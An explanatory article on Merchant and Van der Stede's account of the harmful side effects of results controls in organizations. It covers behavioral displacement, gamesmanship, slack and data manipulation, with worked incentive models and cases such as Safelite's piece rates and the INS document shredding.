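# Merchant and Van der Stede on the harmful side effects of results controls

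## Deciding whether to control by results

A management control system is the set of arrangements an organization uses to get its employees to act in line with its objectives. It can include door locks, approval procedures, budgets, sales targets, bonuses, hiring and training. *Management Control Systems*, by Kenneth Merchant of the University of Southern California and Wim Van der Stede of the London School of Economics, is a leading textbook on the subject. It describes the benefits and drawbacks of each kind of control, including the harm a control can do by changing how people behave. Several of its warnings concern results controls, in which an organization measures what people achieve, compares it with a target, and rewards or punishes them accordingly.

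Merchant and Van der Stede's *Management Control Systems* grew out of a Sloan Management Review article, *The Control Function of Management*, in which Merchant (1982) sorted controls into the types that the textbook still uses. Merchant published his own textbook, *Modern Management Control Systems*, in 1998, and Van der Stede joined him for the first joint edition, *Management Control Systems* (2003). The fifth edition (Merchant and Van der Stede, 2024), published in October, covers side effects in a chapter called "Control System Costs".

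Before designing a measure, a manager has to decide whether to control by results at all. When Merchant wrote his 1982 article, most management advice on control focused on setting a standard, measuring performance against it and correcting deviations. He thought this focus could be "seriously misleading" because in many situations managers can't measure results well enough, and even when they can, another kind of control often works better.

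### Control problems and control types

Organizations need controls because employees are sometimes unable or unwilling to do what is best for the organization. Merchant and Van der Stede, in *Management Control Systems*, distinguish three control problems:

- lack of direction: employees do not know what the organization wants from them;
- motivational problems: they know, but their own interests pull them elsewhere;
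- personal limitations: they know and are willing, but lack the ability, training or information.

In 1982 Merchant had only two classes, and counted not knowing what is expected as a personal limitation.

A manager can avoid some of these problems, for instance by automating a task, making the decision personally, insuring against the loss or subcontracting the work. Three types of control address the problems that remain. Weissenberger (2019), in *Barbara E. Weissenberger Recommends "Management Control Systems"*, calls the scheme an "object-of-control framework" because the types differ in what the manager controls.

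- Action controls govern what people do. A behavioral constraint, such as a password or a spending limit, makes an unwanted act difficult. In a preaction review, a superior approves a plan before anyone carries it out. Under action accountability, the organization sets rules of conduct, watches whether people follow them, and rewards or punishes them for it.
- Personnel/cultural controls rely on selection, training and shared norms, so that people control themselves and one another.
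- Results controls leave the method to the employee and govern what the employee achieves.

Drury (2018), in the textbook chapter *Management Control Systems*, lists four steps in a results control: choosing performance measures, setting targets, measuring performance, and providing rewards or punishments. A retailer that pays its telephone sales staff by commission might choose net sales as the measure, set several thresholds, record each person's sales, and pay a higher rate above each threshold. Drury points out that the great attraction for senior managers is that they do not need to know how to produce the result.

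The types of control do not all solve the same problems. Results controls help with direction, because people can see from a target what matters, and with motivation, because they have a reason to pursue it. Merchant and Van der Stede do not credit results controls with any effect on personal limitations. A salesperson who does not understand the product, for example, will not learn it from a quota. Preaction reviews and action accountability can help with all three problems, while behavioral constraints help only with motivation.

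Feasibility narrows the choice further. Merchant asked of any job whether management knows which actions are desirable and whether it can measure the important results. Management can't tell a film director how to make a good film, but it can measure what the film earns, so results controls suit the job. In property development, results take years to appear and depend heavily on the market, but the techniques for analyzing an investment are well developed, so a firm does better to review the analysis before it commits the money. In a research laboratory, management can neither prescribe the work nor judge its success for years, so the organization has to rely on the scientists' training and professional standards. Where management knows which actions are desirable and can also measure the results, as it often can on a production line, it can use either kind of control, and the choice depends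 on their costs.

### Direct and indirect costs

Direct costs are what the organization spends to run the control. Cash bonuses and internal auditors' salaries are easy to add up. In *Management Control*, lecture slides based on the textbook, Thorén points out that the hours managers spend on budgets and reviews are harder to price. The extra cost can also be smaller than it looks. Merchant gives the example of a small firm whose creditors already require financial forecasts. If the firm also uses budgets for control, it pays only for the additional detail.

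The indirect costs of a control are its harmful side effects, and Merchant and Van der Stede name four. Behavioral displacement occurs when a control encourages behavior that does not serve the organization's objectives. Gamesmanship occurs when people improve a performance indicator without producing any real benefit. The other two are operating delays and negative attitudes. The table gives the usual source of each.

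| Side effect | Results controls | Action controls | Personnel/cultural controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral displacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gamesmanship | Yes | Yes, under action accountability | Seldom |
| Operating delays | Seldom | Yes, mainly from preaction reviews | Seldom |
| Negative attitudes | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

Thorén describes operating delays as "mainly a problem with action controls" and places data manipulation under gamesmanship, next to the creation of slack (spare resources or deliberately easy targets). Readers often mistake every side effect on the list for a fault in results controls, and add data manipulation as a separate fault. Merchant's 1982 article may be one source of the confusion, because he listed data distortion as a separate side effect and had no general category of gamesmanship.

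### Operating delays

Controls cause delays when people have to wait for them before acting. Some delays are trivial, such as the time it takes to get into a locked stockroom. Others keep a company from responding to the market in time. Merchant cites the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson. After its executives bought it from the conglomerate AMF, they could put a customer rebate program in place in ten days. Under AMF's several layers of review, this would have taken six to eight weeks.

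That comparison comes from the executives who had just bought the company, and a rebate that goes through fewer reviews may also be worse. But it is clear how reviews slow a business down, and Thorén says this hurts most in stockbroking, spare-parts delivery and customer service, where the value of an action depends on its speed. Merchant adds that, over time, people who get used to a fixed routine become less likely to notice that conditions have changed or to look for a better way of working.

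Delay is therefore more often a reason to use results controls than a reason to avoid them. A head office that holds a division accountable for its annual return no longer has to approve the division's individual decisions. As Thorén remarks, organizations often adopt results controls to loosen control, so that managers on the spot can act quickly.

### Negative attitudes

Controls can also make people tense, frustrated, resistant or hostile to one another. These feelings matter to an employer in themselves and also because, according to Thorén, they are accompanied by gaming, lack of effort, absenteeism and staff turnover.

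Action controls particularly annoy professionals, who expect to use their own judgment, but lower-level staff dislike them too. Some of this annoyance is unavoidable, since few people enjoy following strict procedures for long.

Under results controls, the resentment has more specific causes. People do not commit to a target that they think is too hard, because effort seems pointless. They also do not commit to one that has no meaning for them or that depends on things they cannot control. As Merchant had noted in 1982, companies often create the last problem by holding a manager responsible for a unit's profit after charging the unit a share of common costs that other people incur. Employees also resent evaluations they consider unfair, and they resent the way superiors apply the system, which can be insensitive or unsupportive even when the targets are reasonable.

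*Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut* (Coviello, Deserranno and Persico, 2020; final version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2022) examines what happened when a large American retailer raised its targets without warning. The data cover 965 workers at two call centers the company ran. The 434 sales representatives earned an hourly wage plus commission. The 531 customer representatives also sold parts, but their pay was almost entirely fixed.

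The commission rate depended on sales minus refunds per hour and on the conversion rate, the share of calls that ended in a sale. In mid-2014 the company raised the two conversion thresholds, from 27 to 30 percent and from 37 to 40 percent, because its physical stores were in financial difficulty. The call-center staff had not caused the change. If their performance had stayed the same, the average sales representative would have earned 13 percent less commission per hour.

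Coviello and colleagues compared the sales representatives with the customer representatives over four two-week pay periods before the change and eight after it. Whatever affected both groups alike, such as a bad batch of parts, drops out of such a comparison. Among the sales representatives:

- the refund rate (refunds as a share of gross sales) rose by 5.8 percentage points, or 64 percent, while gross sales hardly moved;
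- the rate of voluntary departures doubled, rising by 2.9 percentage points per pay period;
- commission pay per hour fell by 28 percent, of which the new thresholds account for 13 points and the workers' own behavior for the remaining 15.

The last figure makes the case unusual. Refunds reduced the workers' commission, so a representative who sold a customer the wrong part spent time on a sale that earned nothing. Someone who just wanted to work less would have taken fewer calls or cut them short, and the representatives did neither. They did not switch to smaller or larger items either. This was not gamesmanship, because the indicator that determined their pay got worse. Coviello and colleagues call the behavior counterproductive. The company's managers interpreted it as a protest against the new scheme, but there was no conclusive proof of the motive.

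Longer-serving staff reacted less. Among the quarter of workers with the longest tenure, the refund rate rose by 22 percent and departures did not increase, while among the rest the refund rate rose by 84 percent. The company probably gained nothing from the change. Coviello and colleagues estimate that it saved $2.78 an hour per worker in pay and lost $3.33 in margin, a net loss statistically indistinguishable from zero. This estimate excludes the costs of handling returned goods, replacing staff and losing customers' goodwill. The company responded with another results control, halving the commission rate of anyone whose average refund rate exceeded 14 percent.

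The study supports Merchant and Van der Stede's point about unfair and uncontrollable targets, but the higher thresholds also cut pay, and the data cannot separate anger about the targets from anger about the money.

### A second list of side effects

Merchant and Van der Stede divide the harmful side effects into four categories. Franco-Santos and Otley (2018), in *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems*, searched the research literature from 1950 to 2017 and arrived at five. Gaming and changed social relationships each appeared in 81 percent of the studies they selected, manipulation of information in 74 percent, selective attention in 55 percent, and an illusion of control in 24 percent. These percentages measure how much attention researchers have paid to each consequence, not how often it occurs or how much damage it does.

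Much of what Franco-Santos and Otley describe matches Merchant and Van der Stede's account. Gaming and manipulation of information together correspond roughly to gamesmanship. Selective attention, in which managers attend to whatever the system measures and neglect the rest, is a form of behavioral displacement. Changed relationships overlap with negative attitudes but are broader, covering trust among colleagues as well as feelings about the system. Franco-Santos and Otley also found that in a Canadian school district that moved away from monitoring and incentives, trust replaced mistrust and corruption fell.

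Operating delays are not among the five. The closest items are minor ones, such as administrative overload and a general rigidity that the literature calls ossification. Most of the studies in the review deal with measures, targets and incentives, so this absence is to be expected if delays come mainly from action controls.

The illusion of control is the real addition to Merchant and Van der Stede's four side effects, which mostly describe what happens to the people under a control or to their work. It is an error by the managers who run the control, who come to believe that the figures show actual performance. Franco-Santos and Otley mention a 2013 public inquiry into a British hospital trust, which found that senior staff had relied too heavily on performance targets while patients suffered neglect and death rates were high. A manager under this illusion will also underestimate all the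 other side effects, since evidence of them rarely appears in the figures.

### What results controls can achieve

The side effects of results controls matter to this decision because the benefits can be large. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), the economist Edward Lazear studied Safelite Glass, an American company that installs car windows. During 1994 and 1995, under new management, the company gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates (payment per unit of work).

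The company kept a guarantee at about the old wage. Lazear writes the scheme as

pay = max(W, be − K),

where W is the guaranteed wage, e the worker's output, b the rate per unit and K a fixed deduction. A worker earns more than the guarantee only when output exceeds (W + K)/b. Under hourly pay nobody had a reason to produce more than the minimum the company required. Under the new scheme that minimum still applied, so output should not fall, and workers who could produce well above it now had a reason to do so. Lazear also expected the workforce to change. The least able workers were no better or worse off than before, while the job became more attractive to the most able, so average ability should rise, and so should the spread in output.

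The data supported all of these predictions. In the 1996 paper, Lazear estimated that output rose by 20 to 36 percent, depending on what he held constant. The final version, published in 2000, puts the gain at 44 percent per worker. Profits rose too. More than half of the gain in the earlier estimates came from the average worker producing more, and some of the rest came from keeping and hiring more productive people. Absenteeism fell, and workers received about half of the increase in their productivity as higher pay.

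Lazear thought the results refuted the claim that monetary incentives can reduce output. They refute a universal version of that claim, but not one limited to jobs that are harder to measure, because window installations are easy to count and monitor. Lazear also cautioned that, although the evidence shows that the method of payment matters, firms that keep hourly wages may have good reasons, such as lower monitoring costs or better quality. The guarantee meant that Safelite's workers could gain from the new scheme and had little to lose, whereas the call-center staff could keep their old earnings only by performing better.

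### The rule of choice

Merchant and Van der Stede advise managers to begin with what the organization wants employees to do and what they are likely to do without further controls. If the two differ, managers should choose the feasible set of controls whose benefits most exceed its costs. The benefit is the increase in the probability of success, and the costs include side effects as well as money. The rule has no formula and could hardly have one, since Merchant describes the side effects as very difficult to quantify. It is useful because it makes managers weigh benefits against all the costs, so that they don't treat a sales target as justified just because it raises revenue.

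Merchant and Van der Stede recommend considering personnel/cultural controls first, because they cost little, have relatively few harmful side effects, and will be needed to some extent whatever else the organization does. Their example is the Brownstein Group, a Philadelphia advertising agency with about twenty employees that was losing 30 percent of its staff each year. Its president found that employees cared less about salaries and bonuses than about being heard and having a say in which clients to pursue. After he made changes, turnover halved and billings reached a record. One small firm with no comparison group does not prove much, but starting with a bonus scheme would have wasted the president's money.

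Personnel and cultural controls may be more harmful than Merchant and Van der Stede suggest. Franco-Santos and Otley found that researchers have written little about the unintended consequences of cultural controls and peer pressure, so the short list of known side effects may be partly because few studies have looked for them. Thorén warns that a strong culture can restrict how its members see the world. Merchant observed in 1982 that personnel controls give little or no warning before they fail.

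Merchant and Van der Stede do not expect personnel and cultural controls to be enough on their own. Some employees will always be less than honest, so most organizations have to add controls over actions, results or both. Action controls are better when a step must be right the first time, such as a large, irreversible investment. Results controls are better when the employee knows more than the manager about how to do the job and someone can measure the outcome well and soon enough.

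The second condition can fail even when the figures are exact. Merchant describes salespeople who sell large construction equipment. The company knows the exact value of each sale, but sales are so infrequent that a month without one doesn't show that a salesperson is idle, and a salesperson could draw advances on future commission for many months while doing no work. The company might add an action control and ask for reports of hours and customer calls. Or it might rely on results controls and survey customers about their satisfaction and their knowledge of its products. Survey results are less precise than sales figures and less directly tied to the long-run profit the company wants, but they arrive in time to be useful and leave salespeople free to sell in their own way.

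## Checking whether the measure matches the aim

A results control needs a figure that is accurate and timely, and raising that figure should also serve the organization's true objective. The degree to which it does so is the measure's congruence. When congruence is poor, the result is behavioral displacement, in which even honest, hard-working employees do what the organization pays them to do instead of what it wants.

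### Why organizations choose incongruent measures

According to Merchant and Van der Stede, a measure can fail to match the aim because the people who design the control misunderstand the true objective, or because they understand it but measure only some of the desired results. A monthly sales quota, for example, leads salespeople to pursue the sales that are easiest to close, which may not be the most profitable or the most important to the company. A research department that has to produce a certain number of patents can file them on minor inventions.

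Besides the patent count, Thorén asks students to judge visitor numbers as a measure for a museum and annual profit as a measure for a firm that wants to grow quickly. Annual profit is a clear case of a misunderstood objective, because much of what a firm spends on growth reduces that year's profit. Thorén attributes many incomplete measures to "overquantification", the habit of measuring what is measurable instead of what is important. Making an aim specific can also lead to an incomplete measure. For example, a company that turned "keep customers happy" into a target of complaints from fewer than 1 percent of customers would miss those who leave without complaining.

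Patent counts have caused this problem. *From a Means to an End*, a study of Danish policy on university inventions, describes how patenting became a key metric in international rankings, partly through OECD statistics. At one Danish university, the number of patents began as an indicator of innovative capacity and became a goal in itself. The study calls this potentially damaging to research and innovation but does not show that damage occurred.

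Drury reproduces a British example in which the measure was money spent. According to a 2015 newspaper column by Dominic Lawson, the Department for International Development had £12 billion a year for aid and paid out a quarter of it in the year's last month to meet a spending target. A House of Lords committee had warned in 2012 that the target prioritised the amount spent over the results. Lawson was arguing against the target, and late spending is not necessarily wasteful, but a department can meet a spending target without helping anyone.

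Action controls cause displacement in a different way, which Merchant and Van der Stede call means-ends inversion. Employees concentrate on the prescribed action (the means) and lose sight of its purpose (the end). Under a results control the organization has specified the wrong end or only part of the right one, whereas under an action control it may not have specified an end at all. Merchant and Van der Stede add that organizations tend to hold people accountable for well-established actions that are easy to monitor, even if other actions matter more. They cite an industrial laundry where lateness and absence had hurt productivity, so it set up a program to reduce them. Attendance is easy to record, but it does not guarantee that employees work well.

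The sociologist Robert Merton used a broader term, goal displacement, for what happens when a rule, process or measure gradually becomes its own purpose. In *When the Means Becomes the End*, Percival gives the example of a form that staff complete because they always have.

### Desired, measured and actual behavior

A diagram that Drury adapts from a 1990 textbook by Emmanuel, Otley and Merchant shows the problem as three overlapping circles. Circle A contains the behavior the organization needs to achieve its goals, circle B what a manager does, and circle C what the control system measures. A manager who wants the rewards attached to C will do more of what is measured, so B will shift toward C. Whether the organization benefits depends on how much of C lies inside A.

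- Where A and C overlap, the organization measures behavior it needs, and rewards encourage it.
- In the part of C outside A, the organization rewards behavior that does not help it.
- In the part of A outside C, it needs behavior that it does not measure, and managers may neglect this work.

Ideally, a control system would measure all the behaviour needed to achieve the organization's goals, but Drury considers this unlikely in practice. The bonuses that banks paid before the 2008 financial crisis left much of that behaviour unmeasured. They depended on short-term sales and profits and took no account of risk, so a manager could earn more by making loans that were likely to fail later.

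The two causes of incongruence correspond roughly to the two areas where A and C do not overlap. A designer who misunderstands the objective will measure things outside A, and one who specifies it incompletely will leave parts of A unmeasured. The diagram does not show how much harm either mistake does, which would require numbers.

### A quota on the number of sales

Suppose a salesperson has ten hours to divide between easy customers and priority customers. A sale to an easy customer takes one hour and brings in $100 of profit. A sale to a priority customer takes two hours and brings in $500, or $250 an hour. The table shows three ways to divide the time.

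| Hours on priority customers | Priority sales | Easy sales | Total sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | $2,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | $1,600 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | $1,000 |

The salesperson closes five priority sales when free to pursue profit. Under a quota of ten sales, the salesperson can meet the target only by spending all ten hours on easy customers. The number of sales doubles, but profit falls from $2,500 to $1,000. This happens without anyone falsifying a report or working less.

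The harm depends on how demanding the quota is. A quota of five doesn't reduce profit, because the salesperson can meet it with priority sales alone, while a quota of eight reduces profit to at most $1,600. A manager who sees the count rise and sets a higher target the next month increases the harm.

The company could instead give points for each sale. A priority sale takes twice as long as an easy one, so it has to earn more than twice as many points, or the salesperson will still prefer easy customers. The points do not have to match the profits exactly, since any ratio above two leads to the right choice here. But someone has to know how long each kind of sale takes, and the advantage of results controls was supposed to be that senior managers did not need to know this.

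### Several tasks and one measure

Economists study the same problem with principal-agent models, in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort the employer cannot observe directly. Older models treated effort as a single quantity, so the employer only had to decide how much effort to induce through pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, so pay also affects how people divide their attention among them.

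Their main illustration is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they do not. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The bonus should therefore equal the value gained on basic skills, the measured task, minus the value lost on thinking skills. If the two kinds of teaching compete strongly, the best bonus can be zero or negative. If work on one makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the case for a bonus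 is stronger than it would be for basic skills alone.

In one version of the model Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer should pay a fixed wage and no bonus. A homeowner hires a contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as care and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot. The proof has three steps:

1. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and does not mind how to divide it. On a fixed wage, the contractor will therefore follow the homeowner's wishes.
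2. Attention is interchangeable between the tasks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes it worthwhile to move all attention there.
3. The unmeasured qualities are essential, so the job is worth nothing if they get no attention. The bonus therefore leaves the homeowner worse off.

This would explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a bonus for speed is less likely to harm it. The proof depends on strong assumptions, mainly that a tiny bonus would redirect all of the contractor's attention. A contractor who takes some pride in careful work would not respond so sharply.

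### How much a distorted measure loses

In a related model, the economist George Baker proposed in 2002 to measure incongruence by the angle between what the employer values and what the employer measures. Budde (2006) shows in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* how the lost value depends on this angle.

Let a be the vector of efforts an employee puts into each task. The value to the employer is f·a, the sum of each effort times its contribution to value. The measure is g·a plus random error. Effort costs the employee |a|²/2, so each additional unit on a task costs more than the one before. The employee is risk-neutral, caring only about average pay, and receives a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of the measure.

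- The employee chooses the efforts that maximize b(g·a) − |a|²/2, which are a = bg.
- The surplus, or value minus the cost of effort, is then b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. It is greatest when b = (f·g)/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²).
- If the employer could simply dictate the efforts, the best choice would be a = f, with a surplus of |f|²/2.

Dividing the best surplus under the bonus by the attainable surplus gives

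(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g. When the two point in the same direction, the bonus secures everything. When they are at right angles, it secures nothing.

In an example with two tasks, f = (3,4) and g = (1,0), so the measure registers only the first task. The best bonus rate is 3. The employee then puts 3 units of effort into the first task and none into the second, producing a value of 9 at a cost of 4.5, for a surplus of 4.5. The ideal efforts of 3 and 4 would produce a value of 25 at a cost of 12.5, for a surplus of 12.5. The best bonus therefore achieves 36 percent of the ideal surplus. Raising the rate to 6 doubles the effort on the first task and reduces the surplus to zero.

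A measure that gives both tasks equal weight, g = (1,1), would secure 98 percent, even though the second task is worth a third more than the first. In this example, leaving out a task loses far more than getting its weight slightly wrong.

In this model employees do nothing without a bonus, so even a poor measure is better than none, and the missing 64 percent is not damage done by the bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees do some useful work for a fixed wage, and a bonus can draw them away from it. The same is true of the salesperson with the quota. So before using the cosine, a designer has to ask what people would do if their pay didn't depend on the measure.

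The formula also requires the tasks to be equally demanding and independent. Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks has value, but the measure counts both equally. The formula gives 50 percent, but the measure achieves 75 percent if work on each task makes the other easier, because the employer then wants some of both. Budde concludes that the important comparison is between the efforts a measure induces and the efforts the employer wants, a comparison that depends on the job as well as the measure.

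### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

The people in these incentive models know that the measure only stands in for something harder to measure. Real managers can forget this. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, use the word surrogation for the tendency to act as though a measure were the strategy it represents. A manager might treat a satisfaction score as if it were customers' satisfaction. The models do not cover this error, because a manager who makes it can pursue the measure in place of the aim while sincerely trying to serve the aim.

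Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, the psychological theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. They expected surrogation to be strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and weaker when it depended on several. Two experiments supported both predictions. Extra measures can therefore cover more of the aim and make it harder to confuse the aim with any one number.

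Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) later tested whether involving managers in strategy would reduce surrogation, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*. Managers who helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no such effect. A company that consults its managers and then announces a decision may therefore get little protection against surrogation.

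The evidence from workplaces is less controlled. In *Performance measurement, cognitive dissonance and coping strategies*, Van der Kolk and Kaufmann (2018) used 34 interviews with professionals and their supervisors in three Dutch municipalities to study how professionals respond to results controls. Many of the professionals saw their work as results-driven but thought its results were hard to measure. Van der Kolk and Kaufmann interpret this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and found signs of it in the vast majority of the interviews.

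According to *Can Performance Metrics Harm Performance?*, IE University's summary of the research, the professionals reduced the discomfort by concentrating on the parts of their work that were easy to measure and, in some cases, paying less attention to the rest. Some no longer "connected" with colleagues after the organization introduced performance measurement. The neglected work belongs to circle A, and its neglect suggests that displacement can happen even when people doubt the measure. But interviews in three organizations cannot show how common the change is, or how much the public lost by it.

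### Making the measure more complete

The obvious remedy is to measure more of what matters. In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan say an employer can pay either to replace a measure with one more closely aligned with the aim or to add a second measure. In the earlier example, a separate measure of the second task would let the employer reward both tasks at the right rates. This would raise the surplus from 4.5 to 12.5, so the measure would be worth up to 8 to the employer.

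The best-known attempt at completeness is the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures that Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992. *Performance Measure Congruity*, a theoretical study, finds that a scorecard can align interests only if its measures properly reflect the firm's strategy. Gibbons and Kaplan argue that managers should develop the measures themselves. They cite the head of Mobil's American marketing and refining business, who said that a competitor could not have used Mobil's scorecard because the benefits came from the hours of work that went into it. Kaplan has a stake in the method, and he and Gibbons call this part of their argument speculative, but it is consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding about choosing a strategy, provided that managers make real decisions when they develop the measures.

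Completeness has drawbacks besides the expense of collecting data. A broad measure, such as a whole company's profit, covers more of the aim but also depends on more things that the employee cannot control. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) points out that firms often choose narrow measures to spare employees this risk, which makes the distortion worse. Adding a poor measure can also do harm. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that stronger incentives on a badly measured part of the job would increase gaming and the misallocation of resources, and recommends choosing managers more carefully instead. Drury warns that a measure may stop motivating employees if they do not understand how their actions affect it.

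Gibbs and colleagues, who include both of the textbook's authors, surveyed managers in car dealerships to see how firms deal with these problems. They asked about up to three formula-based bonuses for each manager, and whether each measure was risky, encouraged short-term thinking, discouraged cooperation or invited manipulation. The dealerships appeared to attach the largest bonus to the best available measure and to use the others to correct its weaknesses. For instance, a second bonus mattered more when its measure encouraged cooperation better than the main one did. Many managers also received a discretionary bonus based on a superior's judgment.

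The survey shows what dealerships do but doesn't prove that it works. Judgment can take account of work that no formula covers, which is why IE University recommends using qualitative information in decisions about pay and promotion. But a formula binds the employer, whereas employees have to trust the employer to keep a promise to reward good work. *Performance Measure Congruity* finds that such promises are not always credible.

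### Measuring over a longer period

Some measures are incomplete only because the organization takes them too early. A bank that pays its lending staff on this year's loans counts the income but not the later defaults. If it waits three years before calculating the bonus, it will count many of the losses too. A longer period brings the measure closer to the aim without adding a new indicator. It is also a natural response to myopia, the sacrifice of long-term value for short-term results.

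Judging loans over three years delays the results and makes them a weaker guide to the lender's work. Drury warns that measures lose most of their motivational effect when reports are significantly delayed, and that managers also take longer to correct problems. Over three years, interest rates and house prices may affect a loan more than the lender's judgment did, so staff bear more risk. Some will have left before the bank calculates their bonus. As a compromise, the bank could pay part of the bonus at once and hold back the rest until the results are clearer, though the first part would still reward this year's figures.

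### Adding action controls

An organization can also keep the imperfect measure and restrict how people improve their results on it. The sales manager in the example could require six hours a week with priority customers, and the bank could have a second person approve each large loan. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such constraints as substitutes for incentives. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making competing tasks less attractive, and when the task is hard to measure, only the second method may be available. They therefore expect employers to let a salesperson on commission do more personal business during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to work.

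Checking quality serves a similar purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay piece rates often monitor quality closely, because workers would otherwise sacrifice it to produce more.

Rules and reviews also have side effects, including the delays and resentment common to action controls. According to lecture slides from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, action controls can also stifle creativity and encourage sloppiness. Such controls can replace one form of displacement with another. A salesperson required to spend six hours with priority customers may sit through the hours without trying to sell anything, which is means-ends inversion. The rule also requires the manager to know how the salesperson should spend the time, and in many jobs nobody above the employee knows this.

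Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest instead that, where tasks can be separated, the employer give the easily measured ones to one person with strong incentives and the others to a colleague with weaker incentives or a fixed wage. In the sales example, one employee would handle easy customers on commission while another looked after priority customers on a salary. This prevents the commission from drawing attention away from priority customers, but it works only if the same person does not have to serve both groups. The salaried employee's work would still not be measured, so the company would have to rely on careful selection and professional standards.

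## Checking whether the number can rise without the result

Even a measure that closely matches the aim cannot prevent gamesmanship, because people may raise the figure without doing the work it is meant to measure. In behavioral displacement, people at least do real work. A salesperson who fills a quota with easy customers does make sales, and the company can correct the problem by measuring profit instead. But if the salesperson invents sales, a quota based on profit will fail as badly as one based on the number of sales.

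### A backlog of zero

One of Merchant and Van der Stede's examples comes from a processing center in Laguna Niguel, California, that private contractors ran for the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS). Its file room had to place passports, birth certificates and other papers in applicants' permanent files. According to the indictment, as described in Broder (2003), *I.N.S. Shredder Ended Work Backlog, U.S. Says*, the file room manager had her staff count the unprocessed papers in January 2002, and they found about 90,000. In February she ordered night-shift workers to start shredding them. By the end of March the backlog was zero, and the workers kept it there by shredding new papers as they arrived. An INS supervisor discovered the shredding in April.

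Prosecutors charged the manager and Leonel Salazar, the supervisor under her, but not the clerks who had followed their instructions. The INS (2003) confirmed that contract staff had destroyed documents without authorization. LawFuel's *A man who deliberately shredded a massive backlog* reports that a jury convicted Salazar on two counts of destroying government documents and acquitted him of conspiracy and three other counts. An appeals court upheld the conviction. According to the opinions by Wardlaw and Rawlinson (2006) in *United States v. Salazar*, the supervisors hid the shredding by calling it "special searches", the center's normal term for a thorough hunt for a missing file.

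The size of the backlog was a sensible measure because it fell by one whenever a clerk filed a paper, but it fell just the same when a clerk shredded one, which was much quicker. The reported backlog of zero was accurate, since no unprocessed papers remained. An inspector would have found the problem by looking for the missing papers in the applicants' files, but not by recounting the pile.

The case is weaker evidence about rewards. The prosecutor knew of no policy or superior that had required the shredding, and thought the manager simply wanted to get rid of a nuisance. Salazar wrote that he had felt he should tell someone but was afraid of losing his job.

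A more recent case shows how hard it is to interpret a falling backlog. In December 2025 U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which took over processing applications from the INS, said it had cut its backlog of requests for certain immigration records by 99.96 percent in three months. Government Executive (2025) reports that a whistleblower accused the agency of using unnecessarily strict criteria to reject requests summarily. The allegation is unproven, but the percentage doesn't rule it out. The number of people who received their records would be better evidence.

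### Slack

Gamesmanship has two forms, slack creation and data manipulation. Slack means resources beyond what the objectives require, or a target a manager has negotiated below the honest forecast. Managers create slack before the period begins.

Suppose a manager expects a profit of 100 but tells head office that 90 would be a good result, and they agree on a target of 92. If the unit earns 100, the manager beats the target by 8. If it earns only 94, the manager still gets the bonus. Either way, the company gains nothing from the manager beating the target, because the profit is no higher than the manager originally expected.

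This works only if the manager has private information. If head office had also expected 100, it would have refused the lower target. Slack is therefore hard to create in a factory that makes a standard product at a well-known cost, and easier in a unit developing new products, where only the people doing the work know what is possible.

Slack wastes resources when a unit keeps staff or money that another unit could use better. It also misleads head office, which may plan its spending around a forecast the manager knows is wrong. But Thorén notes that slack can reduce tension among managers and stimulate innovation. Van der Stede, writing for the London School of Economics' business blog, adds that it gives a unit room to experiment and respond to unexpected events. It also protects managers from losing pay, resources or even their jobs after a bad year.

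Some companies may tolerate slack on purpose. Van der Stede (2001), in *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy*, found more slack in the budgets of diversified firms, but no sign that these firms relied more on tight controls to remove it. One possible reason is that slack reduces the information top managers have to process. Another is that the design of a firm's controls depends on something other than diversification.

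### Data manipulation

A manager who did not build in enough slack may find late in the year that the unit will miss its target. The remaining option is to change the reported result. Merchant and Van der Stede distinguish two ways of doing this:

- Falsification means reporting false data, such as a sale that never took place.
- Data management means steering the figures through accounting or operating choices, many of which are legal.

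Accounting methods change how the company records events. A manager might lower the estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, which raises this year's profit and leaves the losses for a later year. Operating methods change the events themselves. A manager might postpone repairs, cut training, or offer customers a discount to buy earlier.

Suppose the profit target is 100, and the unit will earn 97 this year and 100 next year if the manager does nothing. The manager could raise this year's profit to 101 by reducing the allowance for unpaid bills by 4. Or the manager could reach 101 by offering customers a discount that costs 1 to bring forward sales that would have earned 5 next year (97 + 5 − 1 = 101).

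| Manager's choice | This year | Next year | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 97 | 100 | 197 |
| Reduce the allowance by 4 | 101 | 96 | 197 |
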